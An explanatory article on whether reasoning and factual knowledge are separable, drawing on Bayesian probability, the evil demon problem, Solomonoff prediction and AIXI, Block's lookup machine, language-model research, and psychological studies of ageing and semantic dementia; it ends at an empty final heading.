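# Reasoning ability and factual knowledge: whether they come apart in minds and AI systems

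## What is the difference between reasoning and knowing facts?

Reasoning ability is the capacity to draw good conclusions from the information one has, including new information. Factual knowledge is the stock of true information about the world a mind or system has stored. Ordinary words such as "clever" blur the two, and most tasks draw on both. For example, a doctor working out why a patient has a fever must know what causes fevers and be able to rule causes out. Researchers in several fields nonetheless treat them as distinct. Psychologists separate fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems that require little learned content, from crystallized intelligence, which rests on what a person has learned. Philosophers have long imagined a thinker who reasons perfectly but is deceived by a demon about nearly everything. In AI research the distinction matters because a correct answer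 that a system worked out looks the same as one that appeared in its training data.

In the definition of reasoning, a "good" conclusion is one that the available information supports, even if it is false. If a good conclusion had to be true, nobody could reason well from bad information, and the definition alone would settle how separable reasoning and knowledge are.

### A medical test

Gigerenzer's *What are natural frequencies?* (2011) describes breast cancer screening in a region where 1% of women have the disease. The test is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 9% of women without it. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer?

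The easiest way to find the answer is to count. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and nine of them test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive. Only nine of the roughly 98 women who test positive have cancer, so a woman with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having it.

Suppose a second reasoner has the same test result and accuracy figures but wrongly believes that 10% of women have the disease. She counts the same way and gets 53%.

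| Out of 1,000 women | True prevalence (1%) | Mistaken prevalence (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a positive test | 9 | 90 |
| Healthy, with a positive test | 89 | 81 |
| All positive tests | 98 | 171 |
| Share of positives who are ill | 9% | 53% |

Her answer is nearly six times too high because she started from one false belief about the world. Her calculation contains no mistakes, so checking the arithmetic again would not help her.

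Both reasoners followed Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the hypothesis (the woman has cancer) and E the evidence (her test is positive). The prior, P(H), is the probability that a reasoner gives to the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

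With a prior of 1%, this comes to 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0891), or 9.2%, and with a prior of 10%, it comes to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.081), or 52.6%. The formula is equivalent to the counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the procedure in two steps. The first removes every possibility that conflicts with the evidence (here, the 902 women in 1,000 who test negative). The second scales up the probabilities of the remaining possibilities until they sum to one, keeping their ratios the same.

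Further evidence can correct a bad prior. A positive result is ten times as common among the ill as among the healthy, so each one multiplies the odds of illness by ten. Starting from the true odds of 1 to 99, a second positive result brings the probability to about 50% and a third to 91%. The mistaken reasoner, who started from 1 to 9, reaches 92% and then 99%. The gap narrows in this way only if the tests err independently. If the same harmless cyst triggers the test every time, the second result adds almost no information. A reasoner whose prior is exactly zero will stay at zero whatever the tests show.

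People can also have the right facts and reason badly from them. Gigerenzer put the original question, with the correct 1% in it, to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent believed the answer was between 80% and 90%, and another 19% believed it was 1%. They had every fact they needed, yet most were further from the correct answer than the reasoner who applied the right method to the wrong prevalence.

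In this example the prior comes from a medical statistic, so it is easy to count it as a fact, but often there is no statistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Bayes' rule does not determine whether seeing a hundred black ravens should make one more confident that the next will be black, because some consistent priors make that confidence rise and others make it fall. "Subjective" Bayesians accept any consistent prior, while "objective" Bayesians want a further rule, roughly that one should spread confidence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. That rule is controversial. A sensible prior is therefore hard to classify as either factual knowledge or reasoning. It serves as background knowledge, yet a reasoner needs some prior before any evidence has come in.

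### Deduction, induction and abduction

Bayes' rule redistributes confidence among existing hypotheses but doesn't produce new ones. Philosophers commonly divide inference into three kinds. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true, as in the step from Gigerenzer's figures to 9 in 98. Induction extends an observed frequency to further cases, as when a health service examines a sample of women and concludes that about 1% of all women in the region have the disease. Abduction proposes a new hypothesis that would explain an observation. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each suggested that there was an eighth planet, and astronomers then found Neptune.

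"Abduction" has two meanings. Most philosophers now use it to mean judging that one explanation is better than its rivals, which is the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word, used it to mean forming the hypothesis in the first place, as the encyclopedia's supplement *Peirce on Abduction* describes. Peirce's sense is more useful for asking what a reasoner could discover, because somebody who ranks explanations perfectly will still choose a false one if nobody has thought of the true one.

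Only deduction guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. Induction and abduction go beyond what the premises contain, so someone who reasons carefully from true beliefs can still reach a false conclusion.

### Methods and concepts

By the end of Gigerenzer's session, 87% of the gynaecologists could solve such problems. They had learned no new facts about breast cancer, only how to turn percentages into counts of women. This is procedural knowledge, which means knowing a method, such as long division or how to design an experiment, rather than a fact. It is hard to class as either reasoning or factual knowledge, because people learn and store it as they do facts but use it to get from information to a conclusion. A psychologist who tested those doctors before and after the session would have recorded a large gain in "reasoning" from about an hour of teaching.

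The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that methods are not simply more facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* retells one of his arguments, which adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A student understands every statement in a short argument but cannot see why the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts that too and still does not see why the conclusion follows. The teacher can keep adding statements forever, but at some point the student has to make the inference himself, and more information is no substitute for that.

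Ryle's opponents hold that knowing how to do something is a special way of knowing a truth about how to do it, and they point out that people do learn some methods from manuals. But telling somebody that Turin is in northern Italy is enough for them to know it, whereas a person who has only heard how to swim may still drown. A case of brain damage also suggests that skill differs from factual knowledge. After surgery, the patient known as HM could form no new memories of facts or events, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. The evidence is not clear-cut, however, because HM still relied on verbal information to use the skill and needed somebody to explain the task again before each trial.

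Concepts are harder than methods to classify as either reasoning or knowledge. One reply to Carroll's puzzle is that the student does not understand the word "if", because part of understanding it is being ready to draw such conclusions. On that view, a concept already has some reasoning built into it. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, reject this account of meaning. But even if they are right, nobody could work through the medical example without the concepts of a test, a disease and a proportion. So a mind that "reasons well and knows nothing" must be one that has concepts to reason with but lacks most particular facts.

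AI researchers who want to measure reasoning and factual knowledge separately have distinguished them in different ways. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) counts as factual knowledge only facts about named people, places or things, such as the years of Barack Obama's presidency. It
 puts arithmetic, physical laws and the concept of an election in a separate class, "domain-general knowledge", which it leaves intact when testing reasoning. This definition is convenient for an experiment but narrower than the ordinary one, which also covers facts like the boiling point of water. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes the two by how much a system must do to its information. A system recalls when it finds information and uses it more or less as it is, and reasons when it combines or transforms information by calculating, comparing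 or inferring. The paper treats these as the ends of a continuum. A question from *SynthWorlds* falls in the middle: "Who is the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born named after?" Answering it requires recalling two facts, that he was born in Vancouver and that the city is named after George Vancouver, and taking one small step to combine them.

### Three claims about coming apart

The claim that reasoning and knowledge are separable can mean that either could exist without the other. This is a claim about what is possible, so a single coherent case would support it, even an imaginary one like the deceived thinker. It can also mean that the two vary separately between individuals, so that a high rank in one is a poor guide to rank in the other. Testing this requires measuring many people or many systems. Or it can mean that the two depend on different parts of a brain or artificial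 network. The key evidence for this is a dissociation, a case in which one ability is strong, or survives damage, while another is weak or lost.

These claims do not imply one another. A person's legs are separate limbs, and a person can have one without the other, but their lengths hardly vary independently. People use the same hands to type and to play the piano, yet many do one well and the other badly.

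Test scores from AI systems give evidence that knowledge and reasoning can vary separately. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard theory of human abilities into ten components worth ten points each, including general knowledge and "on-the-spot reasoning" about new problems. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 8 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning, while GPT-5, from 2025, scored 9 and 7. Two models from one company are a small sample, but they are enough to refute the idea that knowing many facts necessarily brings skill at new problems. The scores don't show whether different parts of a model handle knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies found some specialisation among the layers of language models, but they warn against reading it as a strict separation.

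### Language models and superintelligence

A language model is a computer program that produces text using a neural network, a large web of simple connected units. Training adjusts numbers inside the network, called parameters, which store everything the model has learned. In the main stage of training, called pre-training, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Developers do not enter facts one by one. The same process that makes "Paris" a likely ending for "The capital of France is" also makes a correct next line more likely in a worked proof, so facts, methods and concepts are all stored in the same parameters.

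According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers then refine the result by training the model further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. This training has produced models that write a reasoning trace, which is text the model writes for itself before answering. The report gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without a trace answered "sugar cube" and invented reasons to fit. A system with a trace tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and correctly chose the coffee bean. The first system very probably had information about coffee too.

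However, a trace also helps models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with the trace on and off, which kept their stored knowledge the same, and found that the trace helped them answer simple factual questions that need no steps. Most of the gain came from writing down related facts, which made the right one easier to retrieve. Even meaningless filler text helped somewhat. The improvement from turning the trace on therefore doesn't measure reasoning ability alone.

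A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training text ends. A model with a June cutoff cannot have stored the result of a July election, though it might guess the winner. Search tools can supply newer information by adding documents to the model's input alongside the question, without changing its parameters. To test what the parameters store, researchers ask closed-book questions, which the model must answer without search or documents.

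Search supplies facts, but the model still has to choose what to look up, decide which pages to trust and combine what it finds. Stored knowledge also seems to help with this. Gu and colleagues built two matching collections of documents, one about real people and places and one with every name invented. Toronto became Metrovale, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. The facts had the same structure in both collections, and each question required the same steps. Without the documents, good reasoning doesn't help in the invented world, because the model's parameters contain nothing about Caleb Ardent. When the models could retrieve the documents, they still did worse in the invented world than in the real one, but the gap was smaller.

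A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is a much higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how much of the system's performance must come from stored facts, reasoning or looking things up. A system can meet it without knowing everything. If a superintelligence had only the figures in the medical example, with the prevalence wrongly given as 10%, and no reason to doubt them, it would also answer 53%.

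## Could a perfect reasoner be wrong about almost everything?

The reasoner in the medical example had one false belief, which led to one wrong answer. Philosophers have imagined a much worse case, in which a person reasons as well as anyone but nearly everything she believes about the world is false.

### The deceived twin

Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, supposed that a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist had secretly made human perception, memory and inference unreliable. Imaginary twins, Ann and Beth, illustrate the idea. They have exactly the same experiences and draw the same conclusions from them, but Ann lives in the ordinary world, while a demon produces Beth's experiences. When Ann sees a table and believes there is one, she is right. Beth believes the same thing on the same basis, but there is no table.

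Lehrer and Cohen were arguing against reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Beth's eyesight almost never produces them, so her beliefs about her surroundings would be unjustified. Lehrer and Cohen rejected that conclusion. They thought that calling a belief justified means judging how well somebody has pursued the goal of believing truths and avoiding errors, and that Beth had pursued it as well as Ann. Cohen developed the argument further in *Justification and truth* (1984), and philosophers now call it the new evil demon problem. Descartes had used his demon to ask whether anybody can be certain of anything. In the new problem, the demon is assumed to exist, and the question is whether its victims are thinking badly.

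For Beth to count as a good reasoner, her inferences must go wrong only because they start from falsehoods. If the demon also scrambled her logic, so that she inferred "all" from "some", she would no longer be reasoning well. Beth is wrong about almost everything outside her own mind, but she is still right about arithmetic and about how things look to her, so she isn't wrong about almost everything overall.

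### Do the twins have the same evidence?

Timothy Williamson denies that Ann and Beth are reasoning from the same evidence. In *E = K, but what about R?*, he argues that a person's evidence is the set of truths that the person knows. One reason is that evidence is supposed to rule out hypotheses, and false evidence would sometimes rule out a true one. Another is that theories which place evidence inside the mind make it too easy for cranks to count as reasonable. A Holocaust denier who is consistent and blinkered enough may do very well by the standard of how things seem to him, even though he is ignoring a mass of publicly known facts.

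Williamson's own example is a bloodied knife. Ann sees that there is blood on the knife, so she knows it, and it becomes part of her evidence. Beth cannot know it, because in her case there is no knife. The twins therefore have different evidence, even though neither could detect the difference by introspection.

In an earlier book, Williamson argued that Beth's belief is supported by her knowledge that there *appears* to be blood on the knife. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, objects that people seldom form beliefs about appearances and simply believe that there is blood. Kelly imagines two victims of the demon whose beliefs follow their experiences equally closely, except that one of them also keeps noting how things appear. It would be odd if only that one were rational. Williamson now grants that Beth may have no evidence for her belief at all.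 In his view, she is exercising good habits of thought in bad circumstances, and people who call her belief reasonable are responding to those habits.

Kelly thinks this change was a mistake, and compares the demon to a murderer who frames a butler. The murderer plants fingerprints because he expects the police to follow the evidence. Planting them would be pointless if the police decided cases by prejudice. The demon does the same on a larger scale, so its victims must also have strong evidence.

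Kelly's analogy is weakest at the disputed point. The police in the story know that the butler's fingerprints are on the weapon, and Williamson readily accepts that true evidence can make a false conclusion probable. Beth has no comparable fact to go on, so the analogy works only if an experience can itself be evidence, whether or not anybody forms a belief about it. Kelly argues separately that it can, since the most natural justification for a person's belief that she has a headache is the headache itself.

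Kelly says that Beth reasons well from misleading evidence, and Williamson says that she has good habits of thought but hardly any evidence. Both accept that her reasoning ability is intact while most of her beliefs about the world are false, so their disagreement matters less than it seems to for whether reasoning can be separated from factual knowledge. But Williamson's position suggests a limit to that separation. He holds that good habits of thought are, roughly, those that typically lead to knowledge. If so, Beth's thinking counts as good partly because it would work in a world like Ann's, and a connection to truth may still be part of what makes reasoning good, even for someone whose own beliefs are mostly false.

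### Learning from a blank start

Beth cannot correct her errors because the demon controls everything she sees. Another way to test whether reasoning ability and knowledge are separate is to give a perfect reasoner accurate data but no initial facts. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described such a reasoner, which predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. Any data a computer can store can be written as such a string.

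Solomonoff's method considers every possible computer program that might be generating the string. Its prior for each program depends only on the program's length: every extra bit halves the weight. For a string s, the total weight is

M(s) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with s

and the predicted probability that the next digit is 1 is M(s1) ÷ [M(s0) + M(s1)], where s1 means s followed by a 1. Suppose the string so far is 0101010101. A 20-bit program that repeats "01" forever fits it, and so might a 30-bit program that prints "01" five times and then only zeros. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight, so the method strongly expects the pattern to continue. As each new digit arrives, the programs that got it wrong drop out, as in the medical example.

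The method is certain to learn if some program generates the data. If the string follows a fixed pattern and the shortest program for it is 100 bits long, that program starts with a share of at least 2^−100 of the total weight. Suppose the predictor always guesses the digit with more weight behind it. Whenever it guesses wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that have failed, so the true program's share at least doubles. A share can't exceed one, so one that starts at 2^−100 or more can double at most 100 times. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes in total.

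When the source is partly random, even someone who knows the true probabilities will guess wrong sometimes, so the fair comparison is between the predicted and the true probabilities. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001) gives the bound, which Solomonoff proved in 1978:

expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)², over all steps < ½ × ln 2 × K

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, and ½ × ln 2 is about 0.35. For K = 100, the total is below 35, however long the string is. An error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor can be that far off at no more than about 3,500 steps on average, even if the string is infinite.

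The bound depends on how complicated the truth is. More generally, according to *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, a Bayesian predictor's total error is limited by the logarithm of one over the prior it gave to the truth. The limit for a truth with a prior of one in a million is only twice the limit for a truth with a prior of one in a thousand. But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so it guarantees little about small samples.

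K also depends on the programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, though never longer than its original length plus the length of a translator between the two. Changing the language therefore changes the bound by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible over an infinite string but can matter a great deal before then. In a contrived language whose shortest program is a million bits long, nothing guarantees that the predictor will get any of its first million guesses right.

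This reasoner starts with no facts about particular things, but it does assume that some program produces its data and that programs that are short in its language are more likely. Whether these assumptions count as knowledge is the same difficulty about priors raised earlier, and this method relies heavily on its prior.

### An agent that never pulls the other lever

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, to an agent called AIXI that also acts. At each step AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It assigns every computable environment a prior probability, with simpler ones getting more, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Many researchers hoped that AIXI would learn to do well in any computable environment, whatever language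 it used to measure simplicity.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a perfect reasoner such as AIXI may never gather the evidence that would correct a bad prior. For example, AIXI might face two levers, where the left one gives a third of a point on average and the right one always gives a full point. Its prior might put about 99% on the hypothesis that the world is normal as long as it pulls the left lever, but that if it ever pulls the right one, it will receive nothing from then on. The remaining 1% covers every other computable environment, including the true one.

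With rewards scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, pulling the right lever has an expected value of at most about 0.01, because there is a 99% chance of getting nothing. Pulling the left lever is worth about 0.33, so AIXI pulls it. The ordinary hypotheses also predicted the result, so the evidence doesn't favour either side and the probability stays at 99%. The calculation comes out the same way at every later step.

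Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they can build one around any computable rule of behaviour that keeps earning more than some small amount of reward. In a task that rewards correct guesses of a binary digit, a dogmatic AIXI may calculate without error and still stick to a rule that is right one time in three, which is worse than tossing a coin. Unlike a reasoner whose prior for the truth is exactly zero, it could recover at once, because pulling the right lever a single time would refute the dogma.

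Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own actions correctly. It stays ignorant about the actions it never takes. Williamson describes a human version, a manager who closely reads the CVs of candidates of one race and gender and barely glances at the others. Everything the manager believes about the candidates may be true, and he may weigh it correctly, but he has still gone wrong by not reading the other CVs properly.

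The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would soon try the right lever. But some worlds do contain irreversible disasters, where the dogmatic agent would be the one to survive, and the agent can't work out by reasoning alone which kind of world it is in. Leike and Hutter note that an agent guaranteed to explore enough must sometimes do things that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

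Such priors are hard to rule out. Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind them are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring each language to have a short translator to some standard language doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard. AIXI updates and plans ideally, but that is not enough for knowledge. The agent also needs a tolerable prior or a willingness to experiment.

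### Answers without reasoning

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes the opposite case, a system that holds a great many answers and does no reasoning. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible. A machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine would answer sensibly for an hour whatever the person typed, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

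Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly. If he is right, two systems can behave identically while only one of them reasons, because they produce their answers differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

Block's machine could never exist. He allowed for 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, while the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. Block replied that he needed only a logically possible machine to attack a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, which is fair. He also suggested ways to shrink the machine, such as a smaller vocabulary and a branching tree that stores one reply to each remark, but these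 don't shrink it enough. If the questioner makes fifty remarks, the tree still has 10^750 branches. Even if the questioner had only a thousand things to say at each turn, there would be 10^150 branches.

A table of every possible hour-long conversation would be too large to build, so any real system that copes with an hour of unpredictable conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. A system could still pass a short fixed test by lookup, since the answers to a hundred questions fit on a sheet of paper. It could also do without a giant table by copying from others. Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess without working out any moves himself, by playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

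Block's machine is also an imperfect example of knowledge without reasoning. It stores sentences but probably doesn't know what they mean, because it can do nothing with "Paris is in France" except print it at the right point. Leike and Hutter prove that a similar device, a table of AIXI's first moves, can score almost as well as AIXI itself on a proposed measure of intelligence, because later rewards count for so little. To build the table, however, somebody would first have to work out what AIXI would do.

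### Knowledge that has to be worked out

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they determine the result if both sides play perfectly. Either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. People knew the rules for centuries without knowing which of these is true, because finding out requires an enormous calculation rather than more observations. In noughts and crosses, the calculation is small enough for a child to work out that perfect play ends in a draw.

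In standard models of ideal reasoning, a perfect reasoner could not be ignorant of everything. Probability theory requires a consistent reasoner to give every logical truth a probability of one, so an ideal Bayesian who knew the rules of chess would already know the result of perfect play. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. A perfect reasoner in this strict sense would know all of logic, and everything that follows from its beliefs, before making any observations. A deceiving demon could not mislead such a reasoner about these things, but it could still mislead it about physical objects such as tables and knives.

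Solomonoff's predictor has a similar advantage, because it weighs infinitely many programs with no limit on computation, which no computer can do. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) cites a proof by Solomonoff that any predictor meeting his error bound must be incomputable. Time limits make the problem worse. A cipher can turn a short secret key into a long string of digits that looks random. Because a short program generates the string, Solomonoff's predictor would make a limited number of mistakes and then predict it almost perfectly. A fast program that could do the same would break the cipher. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys results showing that an efficient general predictor would exist if computers could quickly estimate how far a string can be compressed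 under a time limit. It also explains that, under standard conjectures in cryptography, learning problems this broad have no efficient solution.

A real reasoner can lack a truth because it has not seen something or because it has not finished thinking. Only the first is clearly a gap in factual knowledge. Even finding what one already knows can take work. Williamson points out that an animal might need to search its memory for minutes before it could tell whether it had a piece of information.

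Once someone has reasoned out a result, others can store it as a fact. For example, computers have worked backwards from checkmate to build tables that give the outcome, with best play, of chess positions with up to seven pieces. A program can play these endings perfectly by looking up the answers in a table, while a grandmaster who finds the same winning move at the board has to reason it out.

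## Do reasoning and knowledge come apart in people?

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided human intelligence into two abilities, a distinction much like the one between the grandmaster and the chess program. He described fluid ability as a general capacity to see relations between things, new or familiar. Crystallized ability, in his account, consists of habits of judgement in a particular field, which a person formed by using fluid ability but can now apply without fresh insight. A child who works out that half of a half is a quarter is using fluid ability, and an adult who already knows it is using crystallized ability.

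Much of the idea came from Donald Hebb, who tested brain surgery patients in Montreal. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) uses the two men's letters to argue that Cattell took over Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them. Hebb thought that finding a good solution for the first time may take intellectual power that isn't needed to repeat it later.

### Testing the two abilities

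Psychologists usually test crystallized intelligence with questions about vocabulary and general information, and fluid intelligence with number series or matrix puzzles. In a matrix puzzle, a person sees a grid of geometric patterns with one missing, works out the rules that connect them, and chooses the pattern that completes the grid.

Cattell's former student John Horn gave an example of a problem that people can solve with either ability, so that a correct answer alone does not show which one they used. A hospital has 100 patients. Some have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Somebody who has learned algebra can call the number of one-legged patients x. They wear x shoes, and half of the other 100 − x patients wear two each, so the total is x + (100 − x), or 100. A child who has never learned algebra might notice that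 the two-legged patients average one shoe each, just like the one-legged ones, so there are 100 shoes.

Fluid intelligence covers only reasoning that needs little learned content, so it is narrower than reasoning ability. Crystallized intelligence includes more than factual knowledge. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* counts procedural knowledge as part of it, along with vocabulary, numeracy and knowledge of history.

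The statistical case for two abilities comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many test scores. Researchers give many people a range of tests and calculate the correlation between each pair of scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose that two verbal tests, vocabulary and general information, correlate at 0.64, and so do two puzzle tests, matrices and number series, but each verbal test correlates with each puzzle test at only 0.32. One hidden quantity couldn't produce this pattern, because if it were strong enough to explain the 0.64s, the verbal tests would correlate with the puzzle tests at about 0.64 too. Two quantities that correlate at 0.5 would fit, provided each test correlates at 0.8 with its own quantity. Tests of the same kind would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and tests of different kinds at 0.8 ×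 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Those figures are invented, but *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* reports that factor analyses of real scores also support two distinct groups of abilities. The number of groups is partly a matter of choice. The WAIS-5, the latest Wechsler test for adults, reports five scores, one more than the previous edition. A factor also need not correspond to any single thing in the brain. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, point out that very different theories of intelligence can predict exactly the same correlations when researchers test each person only once, so researchers need to see how the abilities change over time to choose between the theories.

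### Ageing

The publisher of the WAIS-5 tested 1,660 American adults in 2023 and early 2024 to establish normal scores for each age. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) compared the age groups after weighting them to have the same mix of education. On the scale they used, people aged 25 to 34 average about 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is about 15.

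| Age | Fluid reasoning | Verbal comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 101.2 | 100.9 |
| 45–54 | 95.0 | 103.7 |
| 65–69 | 89.0 | 103.3 |
| 75–79 | 84.5 | 103.5 |
| 85–90 | 78.1 | 94.1 |

An average person in their late seventies would outscore only about 15% of 25- to 34-year-olds on fluid reasoning but slightly more than half of them on verbal comprehension. Both scores are lower after age 80.

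These are different people born decades apart, so some of the gap may reflect how each generation grew up rather than ageing. Testing the same people repeatedly can hide a decline, because practice raises their later scores. To reduce both problems, researchers can test new samples from the same birth years over a decade or more. According to Winter and colleagues, studies of this kind have found the same pattern, so generational differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

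Verbal comprehension is an imperfect measure of factual knowledge because it also involves solving problems in words. An early study by Jones and Conrad, described in *Cognition in Healthy Aging*, measured knowledge more directly. They gave the US Army's First World War tests to 1,191 people aged 10 to 60. Age made only a small difference to scores on general information and a larger one to scores on number series and verbal analogies.

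The age at which crystallized intelligence peaks is less certain. Horn and Cattell put it between 40 and 55 in 1967, according to Euroguidance's *Working and ageing*. In *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (2015), Hartshorne and Germine combined older Wechsler scores with results from 48,537 people who took short tests online. An MIT article reports that vocabulary peaked in the late 40s in the Wechsler data but in the late 60s or early 70s online. The researchers suggested that better education and more jobs that involve reading had delayed the peak. The later peak could also arise because older people who choose to take tests online are unusually good with words.

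Hartshorne and Germine also found that the abilities psychologists group as fluid peak and decline at different ages. Processing speed peaked at 18 or 19, while short-term memory improved until about 25 and began to fall at around 35. Both help with reasoning but are distinct from it, so an older person who takes longer over a puzzle has not necessarily become worse at working it out.

### Losing knowledge to brain damage

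In semantic dementia, a degenerative disease damages the front of the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, and people gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects. *An update on semantic dementia* describes patients who can repeat "violin" or "caterpillar" but have no idea what the word means. They also do badly on tests of the colours, sounds and uses of objects, even when the tests involve no words, so they have lost the concepts as well as the names.

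For *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge* (2014), Hoffman, Evans and Lambon Ralph gave seven of these patients a range of standard tests. In one, the patient heard a word and had to pick the matching picture. Healthy people scored 63 or 64 out of 64, and guessing would give about 6. The patients also did a set of coloured matrix puzzles, scored out of 36.

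| Patient | Matching words to pictures (out of 64) | Matrix puzzles (out of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| J.W. | 61 | 32 |
| M.T. | 50 | 34 |
| M.B. | 48 | 31 |
| P.L. | 43 | 31 |
| P.W. | 33 | 34 |
| N.H. | 19 | 13 |
| E.T. | 14 | 29 |

Hoffman and colleagues judged that everyone in the group except N.H. did well on the puzzles. P.W. could match only about half of the words but did as well on the puzzles as anyone in the group. E.T. had lost most of the words but still solved 29 puzzles. N.H. did badly on both, but her other mental abilities had also started to decline.

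This is a clear dissociation, but the puzzles use abstract shapes, so solving them takes hardly any of the knowledge that the disease destroys. Patients with semantic dementia may deny that an emu is a bird and accept that a butterfly is one. Someone who makes those mistakes will draw false conclusions about birds however well they reason.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that the patients had trouble combining features into a new concept. The patients sorted abstract patterns into two categories, A and B, and learned from being told "right" or "wrong". Patterns in category A usually had a blue background, squares and a single shape, but each feature had exceptions, so the best strategy was to weigh all three together. Patients and healthy volunteers both got 67% right on average, but the volunteers combined features while each patient relied on individual ones. This looks less like a loss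 of stored facts, because the patients could see the patterns and the task didn't draw on old knowledge. So the brain region that stores concepts seems to help build them too, and building a concept from examples is hard to distinguish from induction.

### Damage to reasoning

People with mild brain damage might do better on puzzles than on word tests simply because the puzzles are easier. The evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain is stronger if other people show the opposite pattern, doing worse on puzzles than on word tests. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, cite earlier studies that linked lower fluid intelligence to damage in the "multiple demand network", a set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and upper back of the brain, that become active during many kinds of difficult task.

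Hebb's patients show how easily a test can miss such damage. Surgeons removed both of K.M.'s frontal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and his score on a standard IQ test rose from 83 to 94. Practice may have contributed, since he took tests several times. Hebb and his colleague Wilder Penfield thought the available tests were missing an impairment, and suggested looking for it in how patients planned their affairs or adapted to drastic change.

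Another of Hebb's patients, R.M., had lost part of his right temporal lobe. According to Brown, he scored about 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block puzzles, and he failed one test completely. Hebb remarked that R.M.'s conversation could easily have convinced people his intelligence was intact. His results are roughly the reverse of P.W.'s. But mazes and block puzzles also require spatial skill, so his low scores don't necessarily mean he reasoned badly.

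### Reasoning without language

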